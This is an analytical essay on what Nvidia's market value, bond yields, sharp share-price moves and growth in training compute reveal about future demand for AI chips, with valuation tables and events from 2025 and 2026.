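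The calculation also needs a discount rate. Damodaran used 9% for Nvidia when ten-year US government bonds paid about 4%. They paid 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua, so the equivalent rate is now 10%.

In the simplest case, profit never grows, so the formula V = E/(r − g) becomes V = E/r. The required profit is then the market value times the discount rate, which is $3.35 trillion × 10%, or $335 billion a year. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its third quarter, a pace of $261 billion a year, so its profit would have to rise by 28% and stay at that level forever. At that quarter's net margin of 56%, it would need $594 billion of revenue a year, compared with a current pace of $463 billion. At a net margin of 40%, it would need $838 billion.

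Nvidia's gains on its shares in other companies barely affect the third-quarter figure. But the $226 billion that Nvidia earned over the last four quarters includes about $20 billion of these gains after tax, so a forecaster who uses the yearly figure should subtract them first.

Nvidia's accounts are also under some suspicion. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia would probably miss the 4 December deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and an earlier report that the US securities regulator was looking into possible accounting issues. A correction could change the margin, and therefore the revenue Nvidia needs, but not the $335 billion, which depends only on the share price and the discount rate.

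The next table repeats the calculation at different discount rates for early October 2026, when Nvidia was worth about $5.7 trillion. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, assuming no growth.

| Market value | Discount rate | Profit needed | Revenue at 56% margin | Revenue at 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.35 trillion | 8% | 268 | 476 | 670 |
| $3.35 trillion | 10% | 335 | 594 | 838 |
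| $3.35 trillion | 12% | 402 | 713 | 1,005 |
| $5.7 trillion | 8% | 456 | 809 | 1,140 |
| $5.7 trillion | 10% | 570 | 1,011 | 1,425 |
| $5.7 trillion | 12% | 684 | 1,214 | 1,710 |

To justify its October share price, Nvidia needed to sell about $1 trillion a year forever, assuming today's margin and a 10% return. To justify its December price, it needed to sell less than $600 billion a year.

Zero growth is a pessimistic assumption, because inflation alone would normally raise profits. If investors expect profit to grow by 4% a year, roughly in line with the economy, the required profit next year drops to $201 billion, 23% below Nvidia's current pace. The share price would then be consistent with lower chip sales than today's, whereas under zero growth it implies higher ones.

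Todd's method makes the same point more strongly. If ordinary large companies trade at 20 to 25 times their profit, Nvidia would need only $134 billion to $168 billion of profit a year to be worth $3.35 trillion, which is between half and two-thirds of its current profit. The same calculation required a tripling in 2024, but in 2026 it leaves room for a severe slump. Damodaran's formula gives a result in between. With his inputs and a five-year wait, Nvidia needs $454 billion of revenue at a discount rate of 9%, slightly less than its current pace, and $571 billion at 10%.

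Nvidia forecasts revenue of $740 billion in fiscal 2028, which would bring about $400 billion of profit at the slightly lower margin it expects. Investors who believed that this profit would last without growing, and who wanted a return of 10% a year, would pay $4 trillion for the company. Investors were actually paying $3.35 trillion. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that they doubt Nvidia will reach that profit, doubt it will sustain it, or want about 12% a year to bear the risk.

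Todd then works out what the no-growth case would require of AI companies and their users. Data centres buy 93% of what Nvidia sells, so $594 billion of revenue means about $550 billion of data-centre products. Adding his 80% for other costs gives $990 billion a year, labour at AI companies raises that to $1.4 trillion, and normal profits raise it to $2.2 trillion. Users would have to receive almost $9 trillion of value. The 80% is probably too high now that Nvidia sells whole racks with the networking included. But even if the $2.2 trillion were halved, AI companies would need many times the $50 billion a year that OpenAI was taking in at the end of November.

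### What a single price cannot settle

The sharpest critic of Todd's post, a commenter named Grayden, called its title provably incorrect because nobody can derive revenue, or the shape of its growth, from a share price. Grayden did not dispute the numbers, but objected that Todd had written as if the share price implied the $180 billion figure when the two were only consistent.

Todd accepted that he might have hedged the title more, but defended the broad conclusion, arguing that it survived reasonable changes to the assumptions. He gave the example of Nvidia's profit margin, which was already so high that it was more likely to fall than rise. With a lower margin, customers have to buy more chips to produce the same profit. This is a good argument about margins, and it also applies to market share, but it makes $180 billion a minimum only with respect to those two assumptions. If investors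 had expected Nvidia to keep growing faster than average for decades, a smaller chip market in 2027 would have justified the share price.

The same $335 billion of yearly profit, and so the same share price, is consistent with very different market sizes. If Nvidia keeps its 56% net margin and 80% of the market, all chip makers together sell about $740 billion a year. If its margin drops to 30% and its share to 50%, the total is $2.2 trillion, which is three times as much in dollars and probably more than that in computing capacity.

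Timing is just as loose. At a discount rate of 10%, each of these is worth about $3.35 trillion:

- $335 billion a year for ever
- $400 billion a year for 19 years, then nothing
- $600 billion a year for eight and a half years, then nothing

Someone planning power stations would want to know which of the three paths investors had in mind. Chang raised this objection to the 2024 post, pointing out that a high price could mean $180 billion by 2027 or by 2035. Todd replied that his first estimate covered only how far profit would eventually have to rise. For the yearly path, he had extended Nvidia's average growth of about 35% over the previous five years as one plausible scenario, and checked it against analysts' forecasts. He also guessed that the shares would sell off if growth looked likely to fall below 20% a year. That would link the price to timing to some extent, but it is a judgement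 about investors' behaviour, not a result of the calculation.

A share price also averages over possible futures, which may be very different. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI takes over most paid work and Nvidia earns $2 trillion a year, and a 90% chance that it earns $150 billion. The average is 0.1 × $2,000 billion + 0.9 × $150 billion, or $335 billion. These investors would pay the same as investors who were sure of $335 billion, if neither group minded risk, yet they think the most likely outcome is a profit 43% below today's pace. A reverse valuation would therefore imply a modest rise in chip sales that none of them thinks will happen.

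Grayden noted that a share price is set where the last willing buyer meets the last willing seller, and that the opinions of people who hold no Nvidia shares barely affect it. Todd agreed that the price does not give the average expectation.

Damodaran describes a problem with adding up forecasts for several companies. Investors may value each firm in a promising industry as if it will be among the winners, and the revenues needed to justify those values then add up to more than the industry can supply. He calls this the big market delusion. In late 2025 he counted at least $1.5 trillion of market value attached to developers of large language models, whose combined revenue was below $100 billion. Similarly, the revenues implied by the share prices of Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD may add up to more than any investor expects.

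The calculation also depends on the discount rate, the return that investors require, which nobody can observe. Analysts often estimate it from beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves when the whole market moves. Chang called the standard model behind beta an empirical disaster and pointed to evidence that fast-growing companies can have lower discount rates than others, which would reduce the profits that a given price requires. Todd said that an estimate using Nvidia's beta barely changed his result, and that his comparison with other companies cancelled out whatever return investors wanted from shares in general. The comparison does remove that part, but it does not remove any return that investors want from Nvidia in particular, which may have risen a good deal in a year when customers designed their own chips and Nvidia's founder resigned and came back.

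Such choices can change the result a great deal. Brown reports in *Nvidia Worth $22 Trillion?* that one old-fashioned valuation model put the value of Nvidia's shares at five times their price. But by July 2026 the shares traded at only 18 times the profit analysts expected for the following year, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in DeLong's *NVIDIA since 2012* (2026). Bloomberg attributed this to investors moving their money to other chip companies, especially memory makers. If that is right, some of the fall in Nvidia's multiple gives forecasters information about how profits are divided among suppliers, but little about how many chips the world will buy.

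### Interest rates as a second opinion

A government bond has no profit margin and no competitors, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's interest-rate test avoids several of these difficulties. In 2023 they concluded from it that bond investors expected neither very fast growth nor death from AI.

Rates are higher now, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion. If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the 5.02% yield on ten-year bonds is about 2.5% after inflation. Putting that into i = ρ + γc, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1 as before, gives expected consumption growth of 1.5% a year, far below what an AI boom would bring. The central bank's efforts to lower inflation could alone explain the rise in rates since 2023.

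Critics reasonably reply that the formula describes one typical saver, while AI may affect savers differently. If most of the gains went to the owners of a few companies, most people would expect ordinary growth in their own spending, and those who feared for their jobs would save more, which would push interest rates down. Rates could therefore stay low just before very fast growth.

The other reply is that investors may have little reason to correct a wrong price. An investor who expects transformative AI can bet against long-term bonds, but the winnings may arrive when money matters much less, or when everyone is dead. Chow and colleagues answer that the bet pays off as soon as other investors come to expect transformative AI too, which could happen years before it arrives. That is true, but the investor then has to forecast opinion as well as technology, and most professional investors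 have to show results every year.

In later work, the three economists found that countries where forecasters expect faster growth tend to have higher long-term interest rates after inflation, which supports the main link in their argument. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), looked at US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields moved substantially, but on average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means investors responded to the releases by expecting slower growth or by thinking extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. With so few releases, other news could have affected the result.

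Todd considered AI companies' share prices more useful than interest rates because share prices bear directly on chip spending and AI revenue. The two sources can be reconciled because even the $9 trillion of value from the no-growth sum is only about 7% of what the world produces in a year. If it arrived over ten years, it would add roughly 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth, and about as much to the interest rate in the formula. Bond investors could fully believe Nvidia's forecasts without moving yields more than an ordinary change in central-bank policy does. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against Aschenbrenner's view of AI progress, but they cannot show whether a chip market of $500 billion a year is more likely than one of $1 trillion.

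## What sharp moves in Nvidia's share price show about demand

A forecaster cannot use a single share price to separate expectations about compute from expectations about Nvidia's market share, its margins and the discount rate. A sudden move is more informative, because investors are usually reacting to a particular piece of news. In event studies, economists take a share's change on the day of the news, subtract the change in comparable shares, and attribute the remainder to the company itself.

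If Nvidia falls 14% on a day when an index of chip makers falls 11%, about three points of the drop are specific to Nvidia, and the other 11 come from something that hit the whole industry. Someone studying Nvidia's management would focus on the three points, but a forecaster of AI demand should focus on the 11, because a cut in data-centre orders would also hurt memory makers and AI cloud companies. The 11 points can also reflect a change in how investors price risk. If investors want a higher return for the risk of owning AI shares, they will pay less for all of them at once, even if they expect the same orders.

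### DeepSeek and the fall of January 2025

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. The company lost about $590 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose models seemed to need far fewer chips than American models did.

DeepSeek had published a language model called V3 in December 2024, along with a technical report on its training. V3 has 671 billion weights but is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training it took:

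6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available American model of 2024, uses all 405 billion weights for every token. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, which did as well or better on most tests. DeepSeek also saved time and memory by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while most developers used 16-bit numbers.

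According to the report, the training run used 2.8 million GPU hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. Commentators often quoted this as the cost of building the model, although DeepSeek had said that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made from V3 by further post-training. DeepSeek gave the model maths and programming problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct ones, and the model learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on maths and coding tests. Anyone could download R1's weights, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1.

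Other shares also moved that Monday as they would if investors expected AI to need less hardware. The main index of chip makers fell 9%. Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, fell 17%, and the power company Vistra, whose investors were counting on sales to data centres, fell 28%. Apple, which had spent much less on AI chips than its rivals, rose 3%. Nobody had raised doubts about Nvidia's managers or accounts, so the episode is better evidence about expected demand than anything that happened in 2026. A small change in forecasts could explain Nvidia's 17% fall. With a discount rate of 10%, the growth formula gives a loss of that size when investors lower their forecast of long-run growth from 5% to 4%.

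Nvidia's fiscal 2026 began on the day its share price fell, so its results for that year cover the period immediately after the fall. Nvidia reported first-quarter revenue of $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier. Revenue for the whole year rose 65.5% to $215.9 billion, according to Equibles, a site that indexes company filings. Within two weeks of the fall, two buyers also announced increases in capital expenditure for 2025, Alphabet from $52.5 billion to about $75 billion and Amazon from $83 billion to about $100 billion.

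US export rules hurt Nvidia more visibly. Nvidia forecast revenue of $45.0 billion for the second quarter of that year and said the figure would have been about $8.0 billion higher without new limits on the H20, another chip made for China.

Although growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue slowed from 142% to 68%, the increase in dollars was larger than the year before, at $78.5 billion against $67.7 billion. Nobody can know how much Nvidia would have sold without DeepSeek, but developers adopted its methods and kept buying chips, partly because models that reason at length use more compute per answer.

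The sellers were not necessarily foolish. If they had come to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would be worth half as much, a 17% fall was the right response, even though the bad outcome would fail to happen two times out of three. The timing is harder to defend, because V3's technical report had been public for a month and R1 for a week. The new development was that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. A forecaster who read the technical report in December had the important facts before the price fell, and the next year's orders did not bear out the fall.

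### October to December 2026

The swings of late 2026 were larger in dollars and had far more possible causes. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October, and the company was worth about $5.7 trillion that week. Huang resigned on 12 November over personal relationships he had not disclosed to the board. The table's market values from 19 November onwards are closing prices multiplied by the 24.1 billion shares that Equibles lists.

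| Date | News | Market value at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Record high | about $5.7 trillion |
| 13 November | Day after Huang's resignation | $3.92 trillion |
| 19 November | Two days after record results | $3.52 trillion |
| 20 November | Reuters reports that regulators are examining Nvidia's accounting | $3.03 trillion |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang | $3.98 trillion |
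| 3 December | Huang testifies to a Senate committee | $3.63 trillion |
| 4 December | Reports of a revenue shortfall at OpenAI and a late filing by Nvidia | $3.35 trillion |

Nvidia's own forecasts only went up in this period. The shares still fell about 10% between 13 and 19 November.

Nvidia's market value fell by more than $2.3 trillion over the period, and about three-quarters of that loss had come by 13 November. The most dramatic days came later and do not explain the decline. The company lost about $490 billion on 20 November, gained $950 billion on 23 November and lost $280 billion on 4 December, a net gain of about $180 billion.

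The decline began before the scandal. By 20 November the shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, the longest such run since 2008, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026). Five of those weeks had passed before Nvidia's directors opened an inquiry into Huang on 8 November. By then investors had started to worry about the heavy borrowing behind AI investment and whether that investment would earn enough. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) lists both worries, along with fears of closer political scrutiny after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

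The slow part of the fall looks more like investors changing their minds about AI spending than the fast part does. But the slow part could also be a reaction to a very high starting price, or investors moving from Nvidia to other chip companies, as Bloomberg had reported in the summer.

### Comparing Nvidia with its neighbours

The three large moves look different beside those of AMD, which sells rival AI chips, and the AI cloud company CoreWeave.

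| | 27 January 2025 | 20 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17% | −14% | +31% | −8% |
| AMD | −6% | −13% | +7% | about −8% |
| CoreWeave | not yet listed | −12% | +22% | about −12% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −3.7% | +4.7% | −1.5% |

Nvidia's shares fell on 20 November, closing at $125.53, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, was examining the company's accounting. Most headlines connected the two, but Nvidia fell only about three percentage points more than the chip index, which dropped 10.7% that day, according to 虎嗅网's *美股崩了，英伟达暴跌超14%* (2026). The memory maker Micron fell 13.9% and the chip designer Arm fell 14.1%.

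Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners blamed the fall on slower building of data centres, scarcer funding and weak growth in technology profits. The broker Wedbush thought it was mostly panic selling and still expected the large technology companies' capital expenditure to be about $1.5 trillion in 2027.

Doubts about Nvidia's accounts could also have lowered other companies' share prices. Nvidia's sales are the best public evidence of how much people are paying for AI computing, so if those sales turned out to be overstated, investors would have reason to mark down AMD and Micron as well. The 10.7% may therefore include some of the effect of the accounting scare, which subtraction can't separate from a general loss of confidence in AI.

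Interest rates explain less of the November fall in share prices than they seem to. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reports that investors were nearly certain the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its rate by a quarter of a point in December. If the gap between the discount rate and long-run growth is 5 points, widening it to 5.25 cuts a company's value by about 5%. Prices should already have reflected such a widely expected rise. On 20 November the ten-year government bond yield fell from 5.05% to as low as 4.91% because frightened investors bought bonds, and lower yields should have helped share prices. The extra return that investors wanted for holding risky shares probably rose that day, but it cannot be observed directly.

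The rebound on 23 November is the best evidence that leadership and trust move the price separately from demand. Nvidia's market value rose by $950 billion, the largest one-day gain on record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). At a discount rate of 10% and with no growth, justifying that rise would take a permanent increase in annual profit of $95 billion. At Nvidia's current margin, that would require about $170 billion more revenue a year, over a third of its present sales. Customers did not place orders on that scale over a weekend. If investors lowered the return they required from 10% to 7.6%, that could account for the whole 31% rise in the price without any change in profits.

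The companies that rose most also fit a change in Nvidia's own prospects. CoreWeave depends on Nvidia for its chips, and Dell, up more than 20%, builds servers around them. AMD, a rival that might have won customers if Nvidia were in trouble, gained only 7%. Two other gains complicate this explanation. Micron, which sells memory to the whole industry, rose 19%. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) notes that Oracle rose 12% after announcing that it had the money to build the computing capacity it owes OpenAI, so investors also had news about AI spending that day.

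Associated Press also reports that Caterpillar, which sells construction equipment, rose 7.2% after losing 15% the week before. GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, rose 8.2% after losing nearly 13%. Customers don't buy generators because of who runs Nvidia. Many investors apparently buy and sell AI-related shares as a group, so when these shares move together, the change reflects those investors' mood as well as the expected number of data centres.

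Huang's return also raised Nvidia's market value slightly above its 13 November level, even though the SEC inquiry was still open. Investors either gave the inquiry very little weight or thought Huang's presence would add more value than the inquiry might take away. Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments told Reuters that Huang was "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade".

The falls on 4 December looked more like a response to worry about AI as a whole. Nvidia and AMD fell by about the same amount, and CoreWeave by more, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the quarter. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026), and trading there had ended before New York opened. Semafor reported the same day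 that Nvidia would probably file its accounts late, which the Guardian said helped to push the shares down. But if that had been the main cause, Nvidia should have fallen further than AMD.

The OpenAI report, like Oracle's announcement on 23 November, directly concerned demand, because OpenAI is one of the largest users of AI chips. A missed internal target is relevant to whether OpenAI can pay for the chips it will need next year, but it is weak evidence of how many it will need.

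### The SEC inquiry and the late accounts

Reuters noted that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and that the SEC closes many inquiries without taking action. The New York Times reported that the Nvidia inquiry was at an early stage and might end without civil charges. Neither outlet could say which accounting questions the SEC was asking, according to Dina (2026) in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*.

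The Financial Times and AFP both noted that in 2025 Nvidia began reporting sales by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address, which removed Singapore from its breakdown by country. The Financial Times reported that revenue booked through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion when Nvidia stopped publishing the figure. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) says it is unclear whether the change is connected to the US accounting inquiry.

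Where Nvidia's buyers are located also matters to forecasters. US rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Huang acknowledged to the Senate committee that smugglers had taken some of Nvidia's chips there, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). If some of the demand that Nvidia has recorded elsewhere really comes from Chinese buyers, stricter enforcement would reduce its sales even if AI developers wanted just as much computing as before.

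Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its quarterly accounts. In its notice to the SEC, it disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, which are flaws serious enough that a significant error could get into the accounts without anyone catching it in time. Nvidia attributed the weaknesses to senior managers who failed to set a proper example and did not report relationships as company policy required. It expects to file within the five-day extension that the rules allow, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026).

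The notice told investors to stop relying on Nvidia's earlier conclusion that its financial controls worked, and on the report about those controls by its auditor, PwC. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that, according to the notice, weaknesses in the controls had not caused a misstatement in Nvidia's past accounts but might allow one in future. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, thought Nvidia most likely delayed its quarterly report to add disclosures after Huang's testimony, which would be harmless. He said investors would worry more about a restatement of earlier results.

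The board's own inquiry is still open and covers possible breaches of company policy by senior managers and of export rules. Nvidia is also re-examining some shipments of controlled chips in Taiwan. As of 5 December, neither the SEC nor Nvidia had announced any correction to past sales or profit figures.

In 2022 the SEC found that Nvidia had information in 2017 that cryptocurrency miners were a significant cause of the growth in its sales of gaming chips, and that it had not told investors. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The sales were genuine, but many of the buyers were miners rather than gamers, and they stopped buying when cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45% lower than a year earlier.

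Nvidia's share price had already dropped about 30% from its peak by 15 November 2018, when the company published the forecast that revealed the slump. It lost another 19% the next day. The earlier drop was some warning of the slump, though part of it came from a general fall in technology shares. Nvidia's sales were still rising in October 2018, so rising sales alone are not a good reason to dismiss the fall in its share price in late 2026.

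### What a forecaster can infer

A one-day move in Nvidia's share price is weak evidence about AI demand, and a forecaster should compare it with moves in other companies' shares before using it at all. If Nvidia moves alone, the cause is probably news about Nvidia. If AMD, Micron, CoreWeave and the power companies move with it, investors may have changed their view of AI spending, or their appetite for risk. The forecaster then has to use the day's news to tell which, and on 20 November that was not possible. Even when the cause is clear, the move only reflects what investors expect. Expected demand fell on the day of the DeepSeek panic, but actual demand then grew by two-thirds.

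Nvidia's record gives little sign that longer trends in its share price are a more reliable guide to demand, although scares and rebounds should partly cancel out over time. The table compares the change in its share price over each calendar year with the growth of its total revenue in the financial year that began about a month later. The last revenue figure assumes that Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter.

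| Calendar year | Share price | Revenue in the following financial year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −31% | −7% |
| 2019 | +76% | +53% |
| 2020 | +122% | +61% |
| 2021 | +125% | 0% |
| 2022 | −50% | +126% |
| 2023 | +239% | +114% |
| 2024 | +171% | +65% |
| 2025 | +39% | about +96% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, though eight years are too few to establish much. The shares fell in 2018 and 2022, and 2026 will probably be the third such year, since by 4 December they were about 26% lower than at the start of the year. Revenue dropped after the 2018 fall, but the largest increase in the table followed the 2022 fall, which happened while interest rates were rising quickly and sales of gaming chips were slumping. The 2022 share price was therefore a poor forecast of demand for computing, because it fell just before the AI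 boom.

The gap between Nvidia's share price and its earnings is more useful, because it is large and has lasted through good and bad news. On the Friday before the DeepSeek fall, Nvidia was worth about 40 times its annualized profit for the quarter then ending. Based on the latest quarter's annualized profit, the multiple was about 24 in early October 2026 and about 13 on 4 December. Quarterly revenue and profit roughly tripled between January 2025 and December 2026, while the share price fell slightly, from about $143 to about $139.

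Some decline in the multiple was bound to happen, because buyers pay a high multiple for expected fast growth, and fewer years of that growth remain as time passes. But if nothing else had changed, the price should still have risen by the return that investors required. At 10% a year, it would have gone from $143 in January 2025 to about $170 by December 2026. The actual price was 18% below that, even though profits over those two years were higher than almost anyone had forecast. Investors must therefore expect less profit in later years than they did before, or require a higher return.

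Part of that change comes from factors specific to Nvidia, namely its rivals, its margins and its recent troubles with management and accounts, but the size of that part can't be determined from the share price. A forecaster can reasonably treat the gap as a warning that many investors doubt today's chip sales will last beyond 2027 or 2028. But it is a poor reason to cut a forecast for the next twelve months, when Nvidia's sales depend mainly on how many chips its suppliers can make.

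## How growth in training compute becomes chip orders

Aschenbrenner's forecast of trillions of dollars of AI investment starts from the fact that developers multiply the compute in their largest training runs every year. If they keep doing so, somebody has to buy the chips, but chip orders need not grow as fast as the training runs, because developers can take over chips that other companies were using and a dollar buys more compute each year.

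### Why developers keep raising training compute

Developers spend heavily on training because the effect is fairly predictable. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

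L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both N and D about 3.2 times larger. The second term then falls by 32% and the third by 28%.

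Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. The formula predicts loss, but developers have to build a model to find out how much more useful the lower loss makes it.

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI with public data, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. It found that training compute for notable AI models of every kind grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 150 times as many as DeepSeek's V3.

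The best models have not always used the most training compute. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If training compute had grown fivefold each year over that period, it would have reached 56 times GPT-4's level.

Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and until late 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute on this stage as on everything after it, which is called post-training. They then learned to scale up reinforcement learning, the reward-based method used to train DeepSeek's R1. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it was much cheaper because post-training was so small. In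 Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million.

That saving could not last because, by one estimate, developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, which would raise its cost from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. After that, tripling it would add hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The forecast is hard to check because little public data exists on closed models trained since early 2025.

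### The experiments behind each release

OpenAI's total research spending rose even though the final training run for its flagship model was smaller. Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at small and medium scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases.

Epoch AI estimated what this cost OpenAI in 2024 from press reports of documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI then costed the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced around that year. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. With values from inside those ranges, the sum is:

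60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $346 million

All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D bill.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the calculation for two Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model whose training cost is very uncertain, and without that model the share is about 12%. Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. Because the companies differ in size, the pattern probably holds for other developers too.

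These are shares of spending. Shares of operations would differ because chips run below their peak speed by different amounts in each stage of training. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning uses considerably less, because the model has to generate many attempts. If one stage runs at 25% of peak and another at 10%, the second needs 2.5 times as many chip-hours for the same number of operations. As developers move compute into reinforcement learning, a count of operations will understate how many chips they need.

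Inference spending then grew much faster than research spending. OpenAI's compute bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and about half of the 2025 bill was for R&D. R&D spending rose by about $3 billion and inference spending by more than $6 billion, so a forecast based only on training would have missed two-thirds of the increase. The distinction between research and inference is also becoming less clear, because researchers now use a lot of inference themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

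### From compute to spending

Spending on chips is the amount of compute bought divided by the compute each dollar buys. Comparing one year with the next gives:

growth in spending = growth in compute bought ÷ growth in compute per dollar

Each growth figure is a multiple, so 1.5 means 50% more. Epoch AI's estimates of sales and prices for 24 kinds of chip provide an example of the equation. Its quarterly estimates add up to about $120 billion of spending on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63% after inflation. A dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more computing performance on average than one spent in 2024. Buyers therefore got 1.63 × 1.91, or 3.1, times as much compute.

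Epoch AI finds that the compute in newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted this trend to quarterly sales, but people often quote it as growth in the world's stock of AI compute. The stock grows at the same rate as sales once sales have grown steadily for a few years.

The 3.3 figure also includes the rush after ChatGPT. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that sales of compute had grown about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not contributed to its revenue by July.

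Compute per dollar has risen by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%, or by 45% in ordinary dollars. If sales of compute keep growing 2.5 times a year, then:

2.5 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.72

Spending on chips would therefore grow 72% a year. Given the range for compute per dollar alone, growth could be anywhere from about 50% to 85% after inflation. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 68% in fiscal 2026, close to the central figure.

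But revenue rose 107% in the first nine months of fiscal 2027. If Nvidia's sales of compute also grew 2.5 times, its customers got only about 21% more compute per dollar than a year earlier. That is plausible because compute per dollar improves unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled yearly as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. Between generations, buyers have to spend almost proportionally more to get more compute. Some of Nvidia's recent revenue growth may therefore come from the timing of its products, and some from the higher memory prices it has been passing on to customers.

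The accelerator effect makes chip makers' sales much less stable than the world's stock of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times that, they will come to 33 million and the stock will reach 53 million. The table shows four possibilities for 2027, ignoring worn-out chips and assuming that compute per dollar rises 45%.

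| In 2027, buyers | Sales in 2027 | Stock at the end of 2027 | Spending compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the stock grow 3.3 times | 123 million | 176 million | +154% |
| Buy 2.5 times as much compute as in 2026 | 83 million | 137 million | +72% |
| Double the stock | 53 million | 107 million | +10% |
| Buy as much compute as in 2026 | 33 million | 87 million | −31% |

In the last row, the world's AI compute grows by over 60% during the year, yet chip makers lose almost a third of their revenue. The doubling row is close to Romeo Dean's compute forecast of 100 million for *AI 2027*. Spending barely rises in that row, so even the *AI 2027* scenario does not depend on Nvidia's forecast coming true.

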